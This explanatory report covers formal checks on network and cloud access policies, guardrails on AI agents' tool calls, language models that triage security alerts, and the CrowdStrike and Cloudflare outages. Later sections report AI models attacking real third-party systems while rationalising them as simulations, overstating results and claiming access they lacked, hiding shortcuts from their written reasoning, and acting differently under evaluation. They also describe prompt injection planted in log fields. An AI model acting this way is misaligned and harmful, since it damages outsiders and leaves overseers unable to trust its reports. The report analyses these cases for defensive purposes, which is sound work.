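An administrator states a property by writing a second policy that marks the limit of acceptable access. Zelkova combines the two policies into a formula that is true only for requests that the real policy grants and the second refuses. It passes this formula to satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, programs that search for text, numbers and bit strings that make a formula true. As with the spam detectors, the solver either finds a counterexample, here a request that violates the property, or proves that none exists. Swapping the roles of the two policies checks whether the real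 policy refuses access that somebody needs.

Backes and colleagues give an example of a mistake this catches. A message queue accepts messages from anyone, as long as the source is a topic called "mytopic". Adding the prefix "ForAllValues" to that condition changes its meaning to "if the request names a source, the source is mytopic". A request that names no source now passes, so anybody can write to the queue. A reviewer could easily miss this, but the formula covers requests without a source too.

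### One block, two proposals

Suppose an agent detects someone at 198.51.100.77 guessing passwords on a company's VPN gateway. It proposes to block 198.51.100.0/24, all 256 addresses that begin with 198.51.100. The company requires that staff at a branch office can always reach the gateway. They use 198.51.100.128/25, the upper half of the same range.

An address is a string of 32 bits, and the number after the slash gives how many leading bits are fixed. Zelkova compares addresses with a mask, which sets the other bits to zero. In hexadecimal (base 16), 198.51.100.0 is C6336400. A violation is an address x that satisfies both of these lines, where & applies the mask:

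- x & FFFFFF80 = C6336480 (x belongs to the branch office)
- x & FFFFFF00 = C6336400 (the new rule blocks x)

The solver returns 198.51.100.130, which is C6336482. Any of the 128 branch addresses would have done. The agent then narrows the block to 198.51.100.0/25, the lower half of the range, and the second line becomes

- x & FFFFFF80 = C6336400.

The two left sides are now identical and the right sides differ, so no x can satisfy both. That proves the property for all 2³² addresses, and the change passes. The checker should also confirm that the rule still blocks 198.51.100.77, since a rule that blocks nothing would also pass this proof.

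An hour later, a supplier who maintains the company's warehouse software from 198.51.100.20 can't log in. The solver's proof is sound, but it didn't cover the supplier's access because nobody had listed the supplier as someone who needs the gateway.

Blocking only 198.51.100.77 would have stopped the password guessing without cutting off the supplier, although the attacker might have moved to a neighbouring address. The company could also have computed which addresses would lose access and compared them with last month's connection logs. This check would have found the supplier, but it would have missed one that connects only once a year. AWS's Access Analyzer does something similar for cloud policies. It computes who outside an account has access and leaves a person to judge whether they should.

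### Amazon's policies and real networks

In 2018 Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. On a random sample of a million questions, it answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. That speed isn't guaranteed, because wildcards in policies make the general problem PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as verifying a neural network exactly. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. If they all time out, it returns "unknown". For cloud storage, AWS then treats the policy as public, so a solver upgrade that slows down one query could lock legitimate users out of their own data.

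Even "public" needs a definition, and part of that definition is a threshold that someone at AWS had to choose. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that, among other conditions, Zelkova counts a policy as public if it admits more than a set number of IP addresses.

Decisions often depend on several policies together, so checking each one separately can give the wrong answer. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a role called Ace in one account that requests a photo in another. The photo's policy admits Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, so on its own it appears to deny the request. But Ace's own policy allows it, and AWS grants the request because an account may pass its access on to its members. Barnett and colleagues built a model of the whole authorization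 engine that handles such cases. The model agreed with the real engine on all of the roughly 1,500 test cases, and the tests also exposed two cases missing from AWS's documentation. This is good evidence that the model matches the running service, but not proof.

Inside Amazon, one tool uses this model to check changes to organisation-wide policies before anyone applies them. It looks for new access that should never exist and needed access that would disappear. The model handles about two million requests a week across all its users.

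Networks need an extra step, because routers learn routes from one another and a change on one can redirect traffic on many. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Batfish handles this. Batfish reads the configuration of every device and simulates the exchange of routes until the routes stop changing, which gives each device's forwarding table. It then follows all the packets of interest from their source through the network, keeping at each device only those that its rules pass on. The staff requirement holds if the network drops none of the branch-office packets, and any that it does drop is a counterexample.

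Batfish originally used an SMT solver for this step. Its developers replaced it with binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of packets as a chart of yes-or-no questions about header bits and merge identical branches. This made the checks 12 times faster on one network. The developers measured the current version on 11 real networks with 75 to 2,735 devices. For the largest, which has nearly 16 million routes, a laptop can build the model and answer 100 reachability questions in five minutes. That is fast enough for a planned change, but longer than the whole automated response at QNET. A data centre with 124 devices took about ten seconds.

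*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* reports that, in an early trial, Batfish found many violations in two large university networks, and the operators confirmed that most were configuration errors. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who planned to change two border devices but found, after several rounds of analysis with Batfish, that ten devices needed changes.

Batfish's developers acknowledge its limits. The tool uses a model of how routers behave, and manufacturers don't document every case, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined list. The developers test the model against real router software, which reduces such errors but can't rule them out. Requirements can also be ambiguous. "Hosts in A should reach hosts in B" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, or only that at least one does. A complete check also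 reports violations that don't matter, for example when a firewall correctly drops packets with forged source addresses. Batfish leaves many such packets out of its search by default, so a clean result doesn't cover them.

### A checker between an agent and its tools

An agent acts by calling tools, such as one that edits firewall rules. A checker placed between the agent and its tools can refuse any call that breaks a rule, whatever reasoning produced it, much as the shields described earlier filter a trained defender's actions. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that a language model is a poor choice for the checker. If it refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. A program with fixed rules gives the same answer to the same request every time.

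AWS began selling such a checker in March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call and checks it against policies written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. An administrator can describe a rule in plain English, and a language model drafts the Cedar code. According to *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, automated analysis then checks the draft and rejects impossible conditions, such as requiring a customer to be both gold and platinum. The analysis can also compare a new policy with the old one.

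One of AWS's examples shows why the comparison is useful. A shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition goods. Someone edits the policy so that it refuses them only if the order also exceeds 200 items. The analysis shows that the new policy is more permissive, even though the extra condition looks like a tightening, because an order for 73 items now gets the discount. The analysis cannot determine whether the shop intended that change.

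Rules for agents are harder to write than rules for ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can set its permissions once. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one issue in GitLab, a website for software projects. The agent needs write access to a single comment box, and its next task will need different access. When an agent defends a network, the intruder largely determines the task, so someone has to write the rules without knowing what the next incident will look like.

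*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a checker that blocks the agent's action if the checker itself encounters an error, which puts safety ahead of availability. That makes sense for an agent that issues refunds. But when a defensive agent can't act, an intruder may keep their access, so the organisation needs a fallback, such as calling an analyst or taking a smaller, pre-approved action.

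### What the "provably secure" guardrail proves

The boldest claim for this kind of checker came in May 2026 from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*. Their design treats the model as an adversary that knows all the rules. The agent must submit each action in a fixed format, and a parser that contains no language model extracts the values and discards any argument the agent makes for them. The checker then builds the formula

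C = s ∧ j ∧ Φ,

where s is the current state, j is the action and Φ is the set of safety rules. The SMT solver Z3 looks for values that make C true. If it finds some, the action goes ahead. If C contradicts itself, the checker blocks the action.

In the main test, an agent can transfer up to 500 units of money in total, and only a user with a privilege level of at least 10 can change that limit. The rules are o ≤ ℓ and (ℓ ≠ 500) ⇒ p ≥ 10, where o is the total sent so far, ℓ is the limit and p is the privilege level. Suppose the agent splits a payment of 600 into three transfers of 200. The first two bring o to 400, but the third would bring it to 600, which is above the limit, so the checker refuses it. A checker that evaluated each transfer separately would have allowed all three. The hourly limit on isolated machines suggested earlier could work the same way.

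Wu and colleagues prove by induction that, as with a shield, a system starting in a state that obeys the rules never reaches one that breaks them. The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the agent can act only through the checker, that it cannot alter the rules, and that each action does exactly what the formula records, with no side effects. A firewall command recorded as "block these 128 addresses" might also reset every open connection, and the theorem would then no longer apply.

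The formula has a weakness too, because it can approve an unsafe action when something is unknown. Zelkova searches for a violation and treats the absence of one as proof, whereas Wu and colleagues' checker searches for an outcome that obeys the rules and approves the action if it finds one. The two methods agree if the state and the action fully determine what happens next, as they do with the transfers, but otherwise they can disagree. Suppose an agent proposes to block a computer by name, and the checker doesn't know its address. The solver can pick an address outside the branch office, so C can be true and the block goes ahead, even if the computer is in the branch office. Searching for a violation, with the formula s ∧ j ∧ ¬Φ, would find that possibility and stop the action. Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every action has one definite result. Anyone adapting the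 design to a network would have to guarantee the same or change the formula.

In the transfer test, five language models completed valid runs, and with all five, no attack succeeded and the checker blocked no legitimate transfers. A sixth model produced no valid runs. The solver took 0.44 milliseconds per decision on average. In a second test, an agent tried for 12 rounds to send confidential data from a simulated company to the internet before giving up. The rules already covered these attacks, so the results show that the checker enforces its rules but reveal little about attacks the rules miss. Wu and colleagues present the tests as illustrations, not as a measure of security.

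They also acknowledge the main limit, which is that people write the rules by hand and the proof rules out only violations of those rules, not unsafe behaviour in general. An agent that finds a gap in the rules can do harm while complying with all of them, so "provably compliant" would be a better description than "provably secure".

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reliance on an agent's own description of its actions. The system, developed largely at Google DeepMind, runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records what the command does, and holds back network traffic until the policy allows it. If an agent copies a confidential list of servers into a harmless report and then tries to upload the report, Tether blocks the upload because it marked the report as sensitive after the copy, even if it allowed an identical command a minute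 earlier. Policy authors write the rules in Lean, so they can prove general statements about them, for example that an agent can't access the network after reading a sensitive file.

In two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes activity Tether can't trace in detail, such as database queries, although Tether can block that activity altogether. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data or access. Tether's guarantees depend on correctly translating the recorded activity into the actions the policy describes. A disposable copy works well for files, but few companies have a spare copy of their whole network, so checking a firewall change usually requires a network model such as Batfish's.

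### Which defensive actions have a useful property

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has called for proof that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. Such proof is only possible if someone can state the harm precisely. The table lists actions roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Action | Property that a checker could prove beforehand | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Block an address range | Listed staff and services can still connect | Anyone missing from the list, such as the supplier |
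| Remove a cloud permission | Listed applications keep the permissions they need | Needs that nobody recorded |
| Isolate a laptop | The laptop can still reach the management console | Whether it is infected, and what its owner was doing |
| Disable an account | At least two administrators can still log in | Automatic jobs that run under the account |
| Isolate a server | Another server still offers each listed service | Hidden dependencies, and whether the other server can carry the load |
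| Judge that a login is malicious | None that settles the question | Whether the verdict is right |

The main harm from the first two actions is that somebody loses access, and their rules are already written in a formal language. To check an action on a server, the checker needs a complete and current model of what depends on that server, as a shield does. The last row has no property to prove because "malicious" has no complete specification.

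Some responses take several steps, and the sequence can be unsafe even if each step is safe on its own. An agent that replaces a stolen password might disable the old one and then fail to give the new one to the program that needs it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's entire plan before the first step, including whether the plan can get stuck partway.

The most useful property for the supplier would have been a time limit like the one suggested earlier for isolated laptops. It would have restored the supplier's access even though nobody knew the supplier needed it.

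## Language models that triage alerts in security operations centres

A checker can prove that a proposed block leaves staff connected, but it can't determine whether a login is malicious. In a security operations centre, analysts begin making that judgement during triage, when they either close an alert or escalate it for a longer investigation. They can face tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless, and researchers are testing language models to do this triage instead. A closed alert may get no further review, so if the model wrongly closes one, an attack can continue unnoticed.

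### One login, two verdicts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) includes a condensed record of one such investigation. The alert reported that a simulated employee, Rebecca Blake, had logged in to her mail from an address inside the company. The detector rated the alert's severity 3 out of 15.

The model first gathered evidence from a SIEM (security information and event management system), a searchable store of logs and alerts from many machines. It could list alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a name or an address, count alerts, or look for unusual spikes. An ordinary program ran each search and returned the records.

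The records showed seven successful logins to Blake's account from one address within three minutes. The model hypothesised that a script was using her account, because a person would not log in so often by hand. It classified the activity as an attack, with a stated confidence of 95%.

Another copy of the model then acted as challenger. It received the verdict and the records but not the investigator's reasoning. It objected that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same records. Another copy, acting as judge, agreed with the challenger and closed the alert, which was harmless.

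The experiment ended with the verdict, but a working SOC might then lock the account or isolate the computer. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, grade agents from level 0, which only makes recommendations, to level 3, which plans and acts with little or no human involvement. They found that defensive agents are less autonomous than offensive ones because defensive agents often need a person's approval. A level 3 agent that acted on the investigator's verdict could have locked Blake out of her mail. An action checker could have confirmed that enough administrators could still log in after the lock, but not that anything was wrong with Blake's account.

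### What the benchmarks measure

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tests two skills that analysts need. In the malware analysis test, a model answers 609 multiple-choice questions about logs recorded while malicious programs ran on an isolated computer. In the threat intelligence test, it answers 588 questions about 45 reports on attackers and their methods. A question may have several correct options, and the model must choose all of them and no others to score. Models answered 23–34% of the malware questions and 43–53% of the intelligence questions correctly, compared with under 2% for random guessing on either test. Deason and colleagues revised the malware results after a team at Microsoft found a bug in the benchmark's code. They left triage for later work, partly because the right priority for an alert depends on the organisation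 and is a matter of judgement.

In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, a test closer to an investigation, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) staged eight attacks on a fictional company and collected 57 tables of its logs. For each of the 589 test questions, the agent receives an alert and some related details, and must find a fact from elsewhere in the attack, such as the identifier of a particular account. It has up to 25 steps to explore the database and answer. A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer earns 0.4 if it contains the last intermediate finding on the reference path, 0.16 for the finding before that, and so on.

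Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. These scores are probably out of date because much stronger models have appeared since. The results of a separate test with a shorter limit may stay relevant for longer. In that test, GPT-4o scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.459 with only the tables of existing alerts, and 0.213 without those tables. Part of the gap arises because the researchers built the questions from the alert tables, but the agent also seems to depend heavily on what other detectors have already flagged.

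Microsoft (2025) presents ExCyTIn-Bench as a way for business leaders to assess language models. However, it is a poor test of triage because every question is based on the premise that an attack took place, so an agent that classified every alert as an attack would lose no points for doing so.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests GPT-5's verdicts on 100 alerts. The model classified 98 correctly, including all 50 false alarms. This is a strong result, but the set is small. By the rule of three, zero errors on 50 false alarms means only that the model's error rate on false alarms is probably below 6%.

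### 1,247 alerts

Tsegai and colleagues ran a larger test, in which the model had to find the evidence itself. They replayed four days of recorded activity through a SIEM and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. All the methods used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The counts in the table are calculated from the published rates, except in the last row, which applies a fixed rule to the same sample.

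| Method | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|
| Short investigation | 91 | 1 |
| Longer investigation | 116 | 15 |
| Three longer investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Investigation, then self-review | 115 | 65 |
| Investigation, then checking questions the model sets itself | 158 | 69 |
| Investigator, challenger and judge (AIDA) | 7 | 12 |
| Escalate every alert from two web-server rules | 5 | 0 |

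Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. In the longer investigations, the model dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when no search returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. A search may find nothing because it covered the wrong hour, for example, but the model often treated an empty result as evidence that the alert was harmless. Empty results made almost no difference to the verdicts on alerts that were in fact harmless.

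AIDA, the system that handled Blake's login, records an empty search as a gap in the evidence. It also requires a more complete investigation to close an alert than to escalate one, and it made about twice as many searches before closing an alert. It missed only 3.1% of the attacks. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 US cents.

The last row of the table makes that success less impressive. Two rules that detect web-server errors accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a single line of code checking for those rules would have beaten every language model. On a real network, broken links and faulty programs cause the same errors all day. The researchers had also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. The results were more reassuring in a second scenario with different attacks and unchanged instructions, where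 AIDA missed one of 20 attacks and raised two false alarms in 337 alerts. But if one alert in 1,000 were an attack and AIDA had the same error rates as in the main test, only about 8% of the alerts it escalated would be real attacks.

### A field trial on government code

*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a short note from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists investigation and automated response among the uses of AI for defenders. The British government's first published trial in 2026 tested a use that is easier to check, finding flaws in code. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how teams from nine public bodies met weekly for a month and used frontier models to search the government's public code. They reported 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence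 that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

In this trial, triage meant deciding which suspected flaws deserved attention. One team passed each repository through six agents, each of which challenged the one before. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line, confirmed that the flaw was exposed, and dealt with the false positives. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave the scan results to the model as leads.

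The main lesson about validation was that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can check them. The teams kept the workload manageable by choosing targets carefully and filtering out low-confidence findings before a person saw them. The government also concluded that process design mattered more than the choice of model.

The case study gives neither the number of candidates that reviewers rejected nor the hours they spent. Nobody can therefore calculate a false positive rate, and the £13,000 excludes the reviewers' time, which may well have been the larger cost. A flaw in code also stays in place while a reviewer examines it, and the reviewer can often confirm it by triggering it, whereas an analyst can't test an alert about a past login this way.

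### Tracing each claim to a log entry

The simplest check on a model's verdict is to require the model to cite a log entry for every factual claim. This catches invented facts, which are a real problem. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the AI security company Irregular, describes a state-backed hacking campaign in which Claude regularly overstated its results and claimed access it didn't have, so the attackers had to test the stolen credentials themselves.

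Part of this check needs no language model. In AIDA, an ordinary program records whether each search succeeded, found nothing or failed. A claim that "there were no other logins" can then be traced to a search that found nothing rather than one that failed. The challenger checks whether the records support the investigator's other claims. Tsegai and colleagues did not measure the effect of tracing alone.

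Tracing would not have corrected the verdict on Blake, because the seven logins in three minutes were real and the mistake was in the inference from them. Tracing also cannot reveal relevant records that the model never searched for, and the empty searches suggest that missing evidence is the more common problem.

Attackers can also write parts of some log entries. A web server records the sender's address and the time itself, but it copies the requested page and the browser's name from the visitor's request. An intruder could request a page called "authorised-security-test-ticket-4471", and a model could then cite a genuine log entry as evidence that the scan had permission. A well-designed tracing tool would mark which parts of each entry an outsider can write.

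The intruder can also include instructions to the model, a technique called prompt injection. Ordinary software can have the same weakness. In one flaw from the British trial, an automated workflow inserted text from a public comment into a command, so an outsider could run code by posting a comment. Programmers can usually fix such flaws by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model does not keep them separate. Shahriar and colleagues found that most defensive research on agents deals with injection, but that no single defence does well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together. Tsegai and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that were not written to mislead the model reading the logs, so their results don't show how any of the methods would handle attacks that were.

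### Repeated sampling for agreement

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an organisation might run each investigation several times and take the majority verdict. This catches occasional mistakes. If each run misses a given attack with probability p, and the runs are independent, the majority of three misses it with probability

3p² − 2p³.

If a model misses a certain kind of alert 10% of the time, taking the majority vote of three independent runs reduces the miss rate to 2.8%. If it misses 50%, the vote leaves the rate unchanged, and if it misses 70%, the vote raises the rate to 78%. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, whether it is usually right or usually wrong about that kind of alert.

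The results in the table fit this pattern. The longer investigation missed about half the attacks, and a vote among three such investigations missed slightly more. The vote did reduce false alarms from 15 to 3, because the model was usually right about harmless alerts.

Escalating an alert if any method flags it as an attack catches more attacks. Together, the five simpler methods escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, but also 143 harmless alerts. All five missed the other 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed only about nine, so the methods evidently tended to miss the same attacks. Misleading text in a log would have a similar effect, because every run that retrieves the entry receives the same text.

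Repetition is far more useful when an external check can detect wrong answers. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it could make up to three attempts, retrying only if the benchmark's scoring showed that it needed to. The gain was no larger when GPT-4o also wrote a critique of its failed attempt before retrying. This method depends on a scoring system that a SOC does not have for live alerts.

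### A second model as judge

Asking the model to review its own work in the same conversation made its verdicts less accurate overall. Self-review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but made 79 correct ones wrong. Having the model set its own checking questions corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 verdicts that self-review changed, the model had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the old ones.

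AIDA's judge starts afresh and sees the evidence without the investigator's private reasoning. In the main test, it correctly overturned 31 verdicts. All were false alarms like Blake's, and the judge caught none of the attacks the investigator had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the investigator alone caught 50 of 54 attacks with five false alarms. Adding the challenger and the judge cut the false alarms to one, but the system still caught 50 attacks and used more than five times as much text. Most of AIDA's advantage in finding attacks therefore seems to come from how the investigator gathers evidence.

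The judge has little chance of finding a missed attack if the investigator never retrieved the relevant records. In the second scenario, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the record that had set off the alert, and the challenger and judge both accepted the dismissal.

Using a judge from another company might help less than expected. The researchers also ran all of AIDA on Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, and compared it with GPT-4.1 on the same 300 alerts. Each system made five errors, and their verdicts differed on only two alerts, so four of the five errors were the same. Some shared errors may be unavoidable using the logs alone. Three of the seven attacks that AIDA missed in the main test had log lines identical to harmless ones, apart from the time and a process number.

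Anthropic used a model as judge on a far larger scale in 2026, when it needed to find out whether its models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an AI agent first searched for relevant transcripts but missed a set of test runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That result is encouraging, but four known cases are very few for judging a reviewer, and Claude may have shared the blind spots of the other Claude models it was reviewing.

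### Human review

People can supply context that the logs lack. A colleague may know that an engineer had permission to scan the web server on Tuesday, and can phone Blake to ask about her mail program. People also had an advantage over the trained agents in the 37-machine experiment described earlier because they recognised false alarms. In the British trial, human reviewers confirmed which flaws were real before anyone acted on them.

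Reviewers can catch errors only in the alerts they see. AIDA sends analysts only the alerts it escalates, 230 of the 1,247, so they would see its 12 false alarms but none of its seven missed attacks. To catch the missed attacks, someone has to review the dismissed alerts as well. About one in 145 of AIDA's dismissals was wrong, so a reviewer would need to examine a random sample of about 430 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

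A long run of correct verdicts also gives reviewers reason to stop looking closely. If they see only the model's summary, they miss what it missed and can be misled by any false statement it repeated from an attacker's text. Tsegai and colleagues left open how analysts would use AIDA's records and how often they would overrule the system. A SOC could test its own reviewers by adding known attacks and deliberately wrong verdicts to the queue and counting how many they approve.

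People and models that review alerts one at a time can also miss an attack even when they assess each alert correctly. Irregular describes the Claude-assisted campaign as thousands of small tasks that each resembled ordinary security work, such as testing a login or scanning a range of addresses. The intrusion was visible only when those tasks were viewed in sequence.

### Why a written explanation is not a verified one

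The investigator's account of Blake's logins was clear, specific and factually accurate, but its conclusion was wrong. Verifying the verdict took a separate argument about what else could have produced the same records. The quality of the writing and the stated confidence of 95% did not help.

A written explanation may also omit what led to the verdict. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed fewer shortcuts and left more of those it took unmentioned, so the drop in discussion did not show that it was taking fewer. Training a triage model to produce tidy, reassuring reports could have a similar effect, leaving analysts with less evidence of how it works.

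Asking the model afterwards is no more reliable. In the incident that Anthropic found late, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine during an exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that when Anthropic asked the model about it, the model said 79% of the time that the machine had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was real but still part of the exercise. The model never gave the correct answer, that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party.

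A better test of a model's stated reason is to change the evidence. If a model cites a login from abroad as its reason to lock an account, an engineer can remove that login from a copy of the logs and rerun the investigation. If the model still decides to lock the account, that would suggest the login was not decisive, while a different verdict would show that the login mattered to the model, but not that the original verdict was right.

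### Behaviour in tests and on live networks

All the benchmark results apply to a live network only if the model behaves there as it did in the test. Anthropic's four incidents give reason to doubt that it will. In each, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but mostly discounted it.

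The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out* gives details of the earlier cases. Claude Opus 4.7 was searching for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It identified the system as real in all four runs but never stopped by itself, and in two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 first concluded that publishing a malicious software package on a public site would be wrong. It then reasoned that it was still in a simulation, partly because the date was in 2026, and published the package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 real targets before it stopped.

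Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents it covers to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A triage agent could show either fault. An agent that has practised on replayed logs, where isolating the wrong server harms nobody, might isolate a hospital's server with as little care. This is an inference, because the models in those incidents were instructed to attack and ran without their usual safeguards.

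A test can also overstate how well a model behaves, because the model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety report, the blogger thezvi notes that the new model is much more aware of being evaluated, and that the effect on its results is unclear. An organisation could run a triage model on live alerts for some months without giving it any power to act. That would test its verdicts on real evidence, but not how it behaves once it can isolate a machine.

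## When defensive updates caused outages: CrowdStrike in 2024 and Cloudflare in 2025

Security vendors keep updating installed products because attackers keep changing their methods. In July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In November 2025 a file meant for Cloudflare's bot detector disrupted much of the company's network for about three hours. Both outages came from faults in the software that builds, checks, distributes and reads the data detectors use, not from a model's bad judgement, so verifying the models would not have prevented either one.

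### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on a customer's computer. CrowdStrike updates it with new versions of the sensor's code, including its machine-learning models, and with "Rapid Response Content", which is data specifying the patterns of behaviour the installed sensor should look for. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as behavioural heuristics, separate from the sensor's AI.

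In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. Engineers wrote each detection rule as a row of fields, each containing a pattern to match. The file that defined these rules listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

Nobody noticed the missing value for almost five months. The early rules had a wildcard (a pattern that matches anything) in field 21, the last field, so the sensor never looked the value up. The 12 automated test cases also had a wildcard there. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in that field.

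A program called the Content Validator had checked both rules before release. It passed them because they met the specification in the definitions file, which allowed 21 fields, but that specification described the sensor incorrectly.

When Windows next reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. It read whatever was in memory after the list, treated it as an address, and tried to read from that address. This part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error crashes the whole computer.

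CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the rules without further tests because it relied on the validator, a stress test from March, and the success of four earlier rules of the same type. Those four were not a fair sample, because none of them used the field involved in the outage. Even in a fair sample, four successes out of four would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%. Microsoft's certification tests didn't cover the new rules either, because those tests are run on each new version of the sensor, with the content files that exist at that time.

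### Why the computers stayed down

CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received it but, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* notes, did nothing for those already stuck in a loop of crashing and restarting. The sensor had saved the faulty file to disk. Because the sensor loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early, these computers loaded the file again each time they restarted.

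Administrators had to repair most of the affected computers by hand. TechInformed describes staff deleting the faulty file and, where the disk was encrypted, entering a recovery key on each device. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected, according to TechTarget. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it included machines at airlines, hospitals and government agencies. At ten minutes each, repairing them all would take about 1.4 million hours.

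According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July, and about 99% were online by 29 July, which is roughly the normal level. These percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so the share of crashed computers still down on 24 July was probably higher than 3%.

### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and serves an estimated 20% of websites. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot (a program rather than a person). Website owners can block requests based on these scores.

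The model reads a "feature file", a list of the traits it should consider in each request. A database query rebuilt this file every five minutes, and the network sent each new version to all its machines so that the company could react quickly when bots changed their behaviour (Cloudflare, 2025).

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare changed the permissions on that database to make access control more precise. The query looked up the columns of a table by name without specifying the database. After the change, it also returned the columns of an underlying copy of the table, so the file filled up with duplicates.

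The software that read the file had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and doesn't explain the difference.) The program checked the limit, but its programmers had written the next step as if the check could never fail. When it failed, the program stopped, and visitors received error pages instead of websites.

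Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked large numbers of real visitors. These false positives occurred because the software failed to generate scores correctly, not because the model misclassified the visitors.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers took nearly three hours to fix it, partly because it looked like an attack. Cloudflare was updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. Every five minutes the network could receive a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. Cloudflare had recently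 faced a series of very large attacks that flood a network with traffic, and some engineers suspected another.

At 14:24 Cloudflare's engineers stopped producing new files, and by 14:30 they had distributed an old one by hand. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. Updating the database gradually had not limited the damage, because each bad file still went to the whole network at once.

### The checks that would have helped

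Both companies already released new software in stages. CrowdStrike tried each new version of its sensor on its own computers first, then on those of early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Cloudflare started with its employees' traffic and could reverse a release automatically. But both sent out data far more quickly, as if it were less dangerous than code.

| Check | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
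|---|---|---|
| Input validation | The validator compared the rules with a wrong definition | The software checked the limit, then stopped when the file exceeded it |
| Safe default on error | None for a missing value | None; the software could have kept the previous file |
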